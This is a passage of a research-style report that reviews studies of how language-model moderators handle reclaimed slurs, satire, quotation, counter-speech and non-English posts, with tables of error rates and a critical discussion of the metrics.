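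Developers have put more effort into bias against named groups than into dialect. Google's team swapped the groups named in ShieldGemma's training examples so that the model would treat them alike, but *ShieldGemma* lists differences between groups as a remaining problem. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a sentence also wouldn't teach a model about dialect features such as habitual "be".

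### Reclaimed slurs and the people who use them

Reclaimed slurs are hard to judge even for a moderator with no prejudice about dialect, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets by non-binary users, replaced the slur in each with a blank, and filled the blanks with different anti-LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators, using a written definition of harm, judged 15.5% of the resulting tweets harmful if the writer belonged to the targeted group and 82.4% if the writer didn't.

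The researchers gave three language models the same definition. In one version of the prompt, they also stated which group the writer belonged to and added four worked examples with explanations. The table shows the results for posts by members of the targeted group. The false positive rates are approximations calculated from the published precision, recall and share of harmful posts.

| Model | False positive rate: definition only | False positive rate: with writer's group and examples | Harmful posts caught: definition only | Harmful posts caught: with writer's group and examples |
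|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 97% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | 71% | 22% | 90% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 11% | 65% | 28% |

Given only the definition, GPT-3.5 flagged nearly every post. The definition counted pejorative use of a slur by an outsider as harmful, but the model wasn't told whether the writer was an outsider. Stating the writer's group without giving examples helped only a little, so the missing information was only part of the problem. Adding examples made a large difference for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Mistral mostly flagged fewer posts, so it missed most of the harmful ones.

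In 464 of the posts, the text showed that the writer belonged to the group, for instance by saying "us". F1 scores were even lower on these posts, at 0.24 or less, and Dorn and colleagues concluded that the models don't use such clues effectively. But F1 falls when violations are rare, and the recall figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. GPT-3.5's false positive rate on these posts, when given only the definition, works out at roughly 60%, compared with 81% overall.

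Members of a group don't always agree about their own reclaimed words. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and the b-word. Twenty-one annotators from the Black, LGBTQ and women's communities judged posts containing a slur aimed at their own community. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators' alpha on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

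Some of this disagreement came from missing knowledge. One annotator took the joke "B\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, while another found it meaningless. Other disagreements reflected annotators' personal histories, according to interviews with seven of them. Many of these posts are contested cases that would have no single right answer even with more context.

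Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.80 on posts by members of the group. These annotators worked from a detailed definition of harm, and the researchers removed 88 items on which they had flatly disagreed. Chance and colleagues kept the items their annotators disagreed on because they wanted to study how people differ. They also gave their annotators no training, partly to avoid biasing them.

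Their corpus also shows that Perspective, the older classifier, in effect scored every post with the n-word as if an outsider had written it. Its "identity attack" score differed by 0.14 on average from the share of annotators who would report the post if the writer were an outsider, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if the writer were Black. Perspective never scored a post containing the word below 0.40.

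### An audit of eight systems

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test whether language models do better. They ran four moderation systems and a general-purpose model related to each. The annotators decided by majority vote whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. The table compares each pair by F1, with reclaimed use as the positive class.

| Moderation system | Related general model | Better at finding reclaimed uses |
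|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, slightly |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3, by 0.01 |
| WildGuard | WildLlama | WildLlama |

Training a model for moderation made no consistent difference, and none of the eight models did well. Their kappas with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. Agreement was best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

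WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. It also flagged nearly all the derogatory uses, so it barely distinguished between the two. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. A platform that used it to remove such posts would suppress all the reclaimed uses.

The written policies explain some errors but not others. Llama Guard 3 put almost everything it flagged under "Hate", which its policy defines as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't fit that definition, so these flags look like misreading. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly includes racial slurs. A model that flags a reclaimed racial slur under that policy is arguably following the text, in which case the rule itself would be defective.

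Chance and Chang point out that the systems performed worst on the n-word, which has been reclaimed within Black communities. This is a serious concern if the result holds up. But the annotators also agreed least about the n-word and most about the b-word, and the models' scores followed the same order. When annotators agree no more than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent moderator would have a low kappa with it. With 100 posts per slur, chance alone can also move a kappa by about 0.2 in either direction. The n-word scores therefore can't show how much of the failure is due to the models. WildGuard's 100% flagging rate doesn't have this problem, because relabelling the posts wouldn't change it.

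The study's design has other limits. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard don't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted a safety flag as "derogatory". But a post could be unsafe for another reason, such as a threat, and a derogatory use between members of the same community may break no rule. The paper describes Omni-Moderation as a tool that returns scores but also reports written labels and explanations from it, so it is unclear how well these results represent the ordinary service. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, or closely based on models from that time, and newer ones have surpassed them.

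### What adding definitions changed

Chance and Chang then tested whether a better prompt would help. They had originally asked the general models only whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. In the new prompt, they defined both terms, describing a reclaimed use as one that expresses "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and told the model to assume that the writer belonged to the community.

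The annotators had also received that assumption when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, but the original prompt didn't give it to the models. Any improvement could therefore come from the definitions or from the assumption, and the test can't separate their effects.

F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Since there were only two possible labels, every changed label either corrected an error or created one. Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it created for all three slurs, while the changes by Llama 3.1 and WildLlama mostly created errors.

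The models' rationales changed more consistently than their decisions. Chance and Chang looked for the words that most distinguished each set of explanations. Before the prompt included definitions, the explanations cited features of the post, such as emojis, hashtags or an affectionate tone. Afterwards, they repeated the prompt's vocabulary whichever label the model chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. An explanation that uses the policy's terms isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show that the model understood the post any better. Word counts also can't show how a model reached its decision.

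The definitions also covered eight kinds of context, such as quotation and sarcasm. GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the right one rose from 35% to 40%, and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%. WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, because it began giving the same three answers to nearly everything.

### Why ShieldGemma's higher score was not better judgment

For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a statement to the policy itself that reclaimed language is not a violation, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Policy-as-prompt is meant to allow this kind of improvement, but the violation score fell for both kinds of use, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

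F1 can rise in this way when a model can't tell the two uses apart. Suppose, for example, that 59 of 100 posts are reclaimed uses and 41 are derogatory, and that lower scores make the model clear more of both.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed uses cleared, out of 59 | 22 | 42 |
| Derogatory uses cleared, out of 41 | 16 | 30 |
| F1 for finding reclaimed uses | 0.45 | 0.64 |
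| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | −0.02 |

ShieldGemma clears 37% of the reclaimed uses and 39% of the derogatory ones before the change, and 71% and 73% after it. It is no better at telling the two apart, and kappa is unchanged. F1 rises because most of the posts are reclaimed uses, so a model that had been flagging too many posts gains more than it loses by clearing more of them. A moderator that never flagged anything would have an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's after the change.

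ShieldGemma's scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones, but this doesn't necessarily show that the model can tell them apart. Its score is compressed near 0 and 1, so the same decrease in the logit lowers a middling score more than an extreme one. A decrease of 0.55 lowers a score of 0.50 by 0.13, but lowers a score of 0.90 by only 0.06. If derogatory posts tended to start with higher scores, a uniform decrease could produce the averages that Chance and Chang found. The pattern also varied by slur. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word, scores for derogatory uses fell further.

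A platform might still want the change, because it would wrongly remove fewer reclaimed uses. But it could get much the same effect by raising the threshold, and in both cases it would miss more real abuse.

### Newer models and better definitions

There is some reason to expect newer models to do better. The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 did very well on HateCheck as a whole, while Perspective had wrongly flagged most of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs in 2020. But reclaimed slurs are only a small part of HateCheck, so a high overall score doesn't show how the newer models handled them. Neither Dorn and colleagues nor Chance and Chang audited a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. For AAE, the 2026 studies by Törnberg and by Abdullah and Orji show that prejudiced associations were still common in the models they tested.

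Better instructions might also help. Chance and Chang tried only one set of definitions, without worked examples, and doubt that any definition can supply the judgment this task needs. But in Dorn and colleagues' tests, worked examples cut the false positives of two older models by more than half, while recall fell only moderately. Chance and Chang also treated Llama Guard 3 as a system that a prompt can't steer, although an operator can replace its categories. As a result, nobody has shown how it would classify these posts under a policy that permits reclaimed slurs.

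A platform could also ask the model whether a slur is used to demean somebody, rather than whether it is reclaimed. A rule based on that question might be easier to apply, and it wouldn't always require the moderator to know who the writer is. Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed least about what kind of reclamation a post contained, and somewhat more about whether the use was derogatory, with an alpha of 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.33 for the b-word. Even 0.33 is low, though, and people from the same community would still often disagree about the result.

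## Satire, quotation and counter-speech

Reclaimed slurs are hard to judge because their meaning depends on who is speaking. In satire, quotation and counter-speech, the meaning depends on what the speaker thinks of the words. The post contains a hateful view that its writer mocks, reports or rejects, and a moderator who reads only the surface will take that view for the writer's own. These invented posts from the neighbourhood forum show how the forms differ:

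- **Satire** imitates or exaggerates a view to ridicule it: "Residents demand separate bus for Romanians to protect quality of local potholes."
- **Sarcasm** means the opposite of its literal words: "Oh sure, the 14 was always on time until the Romanians came."
- **Quotation** repeats somebody else's words: "He told my mum to 'crawl back to the sewer'."
- **Counter-speech** answers or condemns hateful speech: "Calling Romanians sewer rats is disgusting, and you should apologise."

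Satire, quotation and counter-speech can overlap in a single post. Quotation marks or open disapproval give a moderator evidence of the poster's intent, but satire often has neither, because explaining the joke would spoil it.

### The "two buttons" meme

On December 24, 2020, a Facebook user in the United States commented on a post with a "thinking face" emoji followed by a version of a well-known cartoon, in which a sweating character cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

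According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* (2021), one moderator decided that the comment was hate speech, and another decided that it broke a different rule, against mocking victims. Facebook removed it under that rule. When the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal as hate speech but didn't tell the user that the reason had changed.

Facebook's hate speech policy banned claims that all members of an ethnic or national group are criminals, and it counted terrorists as criminals. The label on the second button breaks that rule if read alone. The policy also allowed people to share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, if they made their intention clear. Facebook argued that this user's intention was unclear because the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements.

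Facebook also had an exception for satire but had never published it, so the user had no way of knowing about it. The company had dropped a broader exception for humour, partly in response to a civil rights audit, and told the Board that it couldn't define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale. The narrower satire exception it kept covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity meant to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions.

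A majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment. People normally use this cartoon to point out a contradiction, not to recommend either button. The majority took the flag to mean the Turkish government was the one sweating, because it denied the genocide while justifying the killings. They applied the published exception for condemning hate speech and thought the satire exception could apply too.

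The minority thought the user might have been endorsing both statements. In their view, satire can be ambiguous, but not about whether it attacks the Turkish government or the Armenian people.

### What a model would need to reach the same decision

An LLM moderator that removes the comment after receiving only Facebook's published policy and a transcript of the two labels has applied the rule correctly to what it received. It would need the picture to agree with the Board's majority, because only the flag attributes the statements to the Turkish government. *Beyond Hate* (2026) makes a similar point about hateful memes, whose harm often comes from the combination of text and image, although here the combination makes the comment defensible.

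The model would also need information about how people use the cartoon and what the Turkish government says about 1915. A large model has probably learned both from its training data. The thread would have helped less than usual, because the comment was a reply to a picture of a person in a niqab on a page about religion.

Even with all this, the model would not have the satire exception. A platform that pastes only its public rules into a prompt leaves out any exceptions kept in internal guidance. In this case, the published exception for condemning hate was enough for the majority, but a satirical post that condemns nothing hateful could need the unpublished satire exception.

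The hardest part is deciding what to do when the writer's intention is uncertain. Facebook's policy said that it "may remove" such content. The Board's majority and minority read the same policy but disagreed about whether this user's intention was clear. A model could therefore understand the cartoon, the history and the rule, and still reach the minority's conclusion. Testing a current model on the meme would also be weak evidence of its judgment, because the Board's decision has been public for years and the model may have memorized it.

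In its June 2021 reply, Meta (2023) promised to publish the satire exception and to write a framework for applying it. The company had consulted academics, journalists, comedians and satirical publications, who advised that the target of a joke is often a clue to its intention. But Meta said it couldn't immediately have its ordinary moderators make this kind of assessment, partly because it might slow their reviews. A language model could apply a long satire framework to every post without that delay. But it would be less able to replace reviewers with local cultural knowledge, whom the people consulted had also recommended.

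Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* records another promise, to let users say in an appeal that an exception covers their post. The moderator would then have the user's account of what they meant, but a user who meant the post as hate could make the same claim.

### Services with fixed categories

Much of the evidence on counter-speech comes from tools that don't take a platform's policy as input. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services, each of which scores text against its own fixed categories. They ran the tests between March and August 2024, using about five million queries drawn from four collections of labelled texts.

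The table shows two of those collections. SBIC contains real posts, many of which are implicitly hateful, meaning they rely on stereotypes, irony or insinuation instead of slurs. HateXplain contains short posts with more explicit language.

| Service (2024) | SBIC: permitted posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed | HateXplain: permitted posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
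| Amazon Comprehend | 12.9% | 25.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 9.0% | 53.4% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 21.8% | 55.0% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 32.0% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Google Natural Language | 50.3% | 22.4% | 76.8% | 4.0% |

OpenAI's tool missed over half the hateful posts in SBIC but only 9% of those in HateXplain, where it wrongly flagged 41% of the permitted posts. All five services, to some degree, missed more hate when it was implicit and flagged more harmless posts when the language was rough.

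To find out why, the researchers measured how much each word contributed to a wrong score. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "jews", made harmless texts more likely to be labelled hateful, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful texts less likely to be. Counter-speech usually names the group it defends, so a tool with this bias will tend to flag it.

Hartmann and colleagues also sorted 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones by the apparent cause of the error. Depending on the service, counter-speech made up 6–9% of the wrongly flagged texts, and implicit hate made up 19–28% of the missed ones. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often the services wrongly flag counter-speech or miss implicit hate. If 80 of a service's 1,000 wrongly flagged texts are counter-speech, the service might have flagged 80 out of 100 counter-speech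 texts or 80 out of 10,000.

### Twitch's AutoMod

The streaming platform Twitch offers AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds back chat messages in categories such as racism and misogyny. Streamers choose how strict each filter is. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private streams around the turn of 2025 and sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

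Twitch's written guidelines allow certain words that might otherwise break the rules when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. To test whether AutoMod does the same, researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them. One described ISIS as a terrorist organisation whose dangers people should learn about. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

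Those percentages apply only to sentences that a model, rather than Twitch users, wrote around phrases the researchers had chosen for being sensitive. Across the four datasets, AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of harmless comments. Even so, a tool that blocks nearly all of those model-written sentences is in effect enforcing a ban on the phrases, which is not the rule Twitch published.

AutoMod also appears to judge each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments when the team sent them alone, and the same 35 when the team mixed in 100 harmless comments. A tool that works this way can't recognise a reply as counter-speech if the only evidence is in the message before it.

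In the same study, the researchers also put Twitch's guidelines into the prompts of seven language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and asked them to judge 10,000 comments. The models did better than AutoMod overall. But the researchers didn't test them on the empowering and educational sentences, so the results can't show whether reading the exception made the models apply it.

### Use and mention

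Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Similarly, someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the claim, while someone who replies that it is false only mentions it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply that rejected it. The statement and reply typically shared three or four consecutive words. GPT-4, now long superseded, wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate as hate speech and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective's "identity attack" score flagged 21.1% of the same replies.

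In HateCheck, the same Perspective score flagged 84% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. Much of the difference probably comes from the test sentences. HateCheck's examples repeat the hateful statement itself, while the experts who wrote the replies in this study mostly borrowed only a few words. An error rate for counter-speech therefore depends heavily on how much of the original each reply repeats.

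The study also tested what triggers the mistakes. In the part on false claims, GPT-4 flagged 25% of the replies that contained quotation marks and about 10% of the others. Quotation marks are the clearest sign of a quotation, but people tend to use them when the words they are repeating are especially harsh. The models made fewer mistakes when a reply rejected the claim forcefully, for example by calling it a lie. Satire is at the other extreme because the writer may never state any disagreement.

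Gligorić and colleagues then changed the prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, tell GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, give worked examples, and ask for step-by-step reasoning. The added instruction closely resembles line 2 of the forum's policy, which permits quoting an insult to criticise it, though GPT-4 had not been given a platform's policy.

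| GPT-4's prompt | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With instruction, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

This is good evidence that a written instruction can correct a misreading. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of hate caught fell by only 2.4 points. On a service with equal numbers of these replies and hateful posts, the new prompt would prevent about three wrongful removals for every additional hateful post it missed. If hateful posts outnumbered the replies by more than three to one, the additional misses would outnumber the prevented removals. A platform might still prefer the new prompt, depending on how it weighs the two errors.

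Judging from the percentages, the hate speech test also contained only about 90 replies, so the exact rates are uncertain. The hateful statements in it were sincere and undisguised, but the researchers warn that their prompt could let through harmful posts disguised as counter-speech, such as a post that "reports" an insult mainly to spread it. On a live service, the instruction could therefore let through more harmful posts than the test suggests.

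### Hate presented as a joke

People who want to spread hate can also present it as humour. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had let through, including jokes built on stereotypes about Black people, Muslims and Jews. When the researchers replaced the name of each group with a slur, AutoMod blocked all 110, because it reacted only to the slurs and not to the hateful content that was already there.

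Some guard models have a similar weakness even though they read a set of written categories. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, give the example of a tweet whose writer has just seen a woman park perfectly and calls it "a first for me". Human annotators had labelled it sexist and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma passed it as safe. The tweet is hard to classify because every word is polite and the insult is only implied. A single tweet can't establish an error rate, and many platforms would leave this one up.

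Irony can hide hostility. Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, had GPT-4 Turbo write several types of hateful posts. As an example of irony, it wrote that African migrants are surely very grateful for the generous welfare they get from European taxpayers. Read literally, the post is a compliment, and someone mocking anti-immigrant complaints could also post it word for word.

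The same model can make both kinds of error when judging memes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models' explanations for their judgments of hateful memes, and lists oversensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate as recurring problems. It also describes cases in which the model gave the right label for a bad reason.

Training a model on sarcasm doesn't necessarily reduce both false flags and missed hate. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a BERT-based classifier, an older type of model that doesn't read a policy, on sarcastic Reddit comments before training it to detect hate. On implicit hate, the sarcasm training raised precision by 8.8% but lowered recall by 7.4%, so a larger share of the classifier's flags were correct, but it missed more of the hate. On another dataset that mixed implicit and explicit hate, the same training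 raised recall by 9.7%.

### What a satire exception costs

A policy with no satire exception removes both the sincere and satirical versions of a hateful statement. If the policy has an exception, the moderator has to tell them apart. Mistaking satire for sincerity produces a false positive, and the opposite error produces a false negative.

Recent tests suggest that language models are not very good at recognizing satire. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) took sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites, replaced some words with English, German, French or Italian ones, and asked models whether each sentence was satirical or factual. They gave the models no moderation policy or examples.

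| Model | Factual sentences called satire | Satirical sentences called factual | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 27.8% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.6% | 19.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.5% | 10.1% | 29.3% |

GPT-6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the table, missed far less satire than GPT-5 mini, but it also labelled almost half of the factual sentences as satire. Its average error was nearly the same as GPT-5 mini's, so the models differ mainly in how readily they label a sentence as satire, not in how well they recognise satire.

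The next table illustrates how each model would apply a satire exception to 100 hypothetical posts that make the same hateful claim, 30 satirically and 70 sincerely. It assumes that each model would make errors at the same rates on these posts as it did on the news sentences.

| Invented example | Satirical posts removed, out of 30 | Sincere posts left up, out of 70 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
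| No satire exception | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Exception, with GPT-5 mini's error rates | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Exception, with Gemma 4's error rates | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Exception, with GPT-6 Luna's error rates | 3 | 34 | 37 |

The exception saves most of the satire in every case, but it barely reduces the total number of mistakes and can increase it. The result depends on the mix of posts. With 70 satirical posts and 30 sincere ones, a policy with no exception would cause 70 mistakes, while an exception applied with GPT-6 Luna's error rates would cause about 22. A satire exception could therefore help on a page for political cartoons but would do harm on a forum full of sincere abuse.

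Real posts could be easier or harder than these sentences. Smădu and colleagues used single sentences without the rest of the article, with labels in place of the names of people, places and organisations. Readers therefore can't see which politician a sentence is about, which is one of the best clues that it is a joke. Mixing in words from another language may also have made the task harder.

Specially trained classifiers can score much higher. In *WISE*, Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025) trained small models to separate satire from fake news in 20,000 posts, and the best was right 87.6% of the time. Like Perspective, these models don't use a written policy. Such high scores also need some caution because, according to earlier work cited by Smădu and colleagues, satire detectors had learned to recognise the publication a text came from, which wouldn't help with a joke by an ordinary user.

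A platform can word the exception to favor one kind of error over the other. If it requires users to state their intention, as the Board's minority wanted for posts that aren't obviously satirical, fewer hateful posts will get through as jokes. The majority objected that satire loses much of its effect when people have to announce it. A platform could instead tell the model to identify whom the post ridicules and apply the exception only if the target is the hateful view or the people who hold it. This rule would fit the "two buttons" meme, where the flag shows who is being ridiculed, but none of these studies tested it.

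No policy wording will settle every case, because informed people disagree about what counts as satire. In the "two buttons" case, the user told the Board that the comment was meant to point out "the irony of a particular historical event". The majority thought this was clear from the meme itself, while the minority found that the user hadn't adequately explained the satire.

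## Languages other than English

Large platforms usually write one moderation policy in English and apply it to posts in every language. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, found that Meta, X and YouTube do this, with exceptions for elections and crises. An LLM moderator can easily be used the same way. It is given the English policy and, for example, a Swahili post, and has to interpret the post and decide which English category covers it, if any.

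### Where the arrangement can break

About 64% of websites are in English, although only 16% of people speak it. Researchers call a language low-resource if it lacks good data for training models. Tamil and Swahili are both low-resource, even though each has roughly 80 million speakers. A model trained on little Swahili text will have been trained on even less abusive Swahili text.

How models split up text can make this worse. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, usually according to how often strings of characters occur in its training data. Common English words stay whole, while words in a low-resource language may break in arbitrary places. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists who build moderation tools or language models for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One cited the Quechua word "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely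 speak"), which joins "rima" (speak), "nqa" (future) and "kuma" (emphasis). A tokenizer that produced "riman", "qak" and "uma" would hide all three parts. It would also turn one word into several tokens, so each post takes more computation to process. The specialist's team got much better results with a tokenizer designed around Quechua word structure. Most of the interviewees' examples concern older models such as multilingual BERT, so they don't show how much this still harms large language models.

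Many people also write Tamil, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, without fixed spellings. In Tamil, "ama" means "yes" and "amma" means "mother". Social media users write both as "aammaa", stretching "ama" to show enthusiasm and distorting "amma" in gendered slurs.

Some posts mix two languages in one sentence. Language identification software often confuses Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text, because Tamil, Kannada and Telugu share many roots. A platform that uses this software to choose a reviewer or a model may send the post to the wrong one. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that the developers of multilingual guard models such as PolyGuard had not directly studied Bangla in Latin letters, Bangla mixed with English, or regional Bangla.

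Slang changes faster than training data is updated. Sheng, which young Kenyans speak, mixes Swahili with English and constantly gains new words. Researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate handled outdated Sheng better than newer Sheng.

In all these cases the model misreads the post, but the policy itself can also fail to fit the language. Former moderators told Elswah and colleagues about a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of its examples of offensive speech meant nothing in Quechua, while some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so moderators had no clear violation to enforce. Tamil users said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic.

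A model with perfect Tamil would make the same mistake under that policy, because the policy omits caste. With policy-as-prompt, the platform could add caste in a minute, but someone who knows the region has to notice that it is missing. Elswah and colleagues found that companies often hired policy staff who didn't speak the languages they were responsible for.

### Translating the post first

A platform can instead translate each post into English before a model judges it. This was reasonable when models understood English far better than any other language. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a system that used Google Translate on Bengali, Hindi and German texts because Llama 2 couldn't understand the originals, although the translation lost some linguistic features.

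Some platforms also translate posts for human reviewers. Moderators in the Tamil study received posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language. A representative of another company said the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

Translating posts before moderating them helps most when the translation system handles the language much better than the moderation model does. But both need data in each language, so they tend to be weak in the same languages. Quechua researchers complained that technology companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Translation also removes the original spelling, dialect and word choice, which are sometimes the best evidence of what a post means. A model that processes the original text can at least use whatever it has learned about those words.

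The best available figures on the usual arrangement come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026). It started with questions that health workers, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to trip up a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Two other models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate translated everything into ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores for some of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

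| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
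| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

About half of the conversations break their policy, so a model that flagged all of them would have an F1 score of about 67%. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 score below that even in English, because they used their own fixed categories here instead of the policies.

Of the ten models that can use a supplied policy, eight did better with the English policy than with the translated one. Poor translation may explain some of this. The Igbo policies averaged 43 out of 100 on an automatic check, compared with 92 for the Igbo conversations. The team discarded any pair if either part scored 70 or below, but subtler errors may have remained. For now, a platform seems better off keeping the English policy than running it through a translator. A version written by a local speaker might do better than either.

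The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored far lower than the smaller one when both texts were in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training had tied the larger model too closely to English. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b, the general model it came from, also fell to 64.6%, below the smaller general model's 75.4%.

The first column also shows that translating the conversations back into English could raise Llama 3.3 from 87.6% to 98.5% at most, if the translation were perfect. But this test is unusually easy for translation, because the African-language conversations were themselves translated from fluent English, and another translator can probably recover most of the original. A Nairobi teenager's Sheng would be harder to translate. To choose between the two designs, a platform would need to test both on posts written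 by local people.

The ten languages in the average also had very different error rates. With an English policy, the models misclassified 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of the Ewe ones. Both languages had more than 300 test items, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Has the gap with English narrowed?

Guard models from 2024 often missed harmful text in languages other than English. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with a model trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. Later that year, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, which it says supports 119 languages and dialects. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of mostly toxic prompts. Qwen3Guard can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Its strict setting counts controversial texts as violations,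 while its loose setting permits them.

| Guard model | F1, English | F1, Arabic | F1, average of 30 less prominent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (2024) | 93.9% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| PolyGuard (2025) | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (2025), strict | 92.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (2025), loose | 74.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |

The gap between English and the 30 other languages shrank from 56 points for WildGuard to 8 for Qwen3Guard on its strict setting, but only to 31 on its loose setting.

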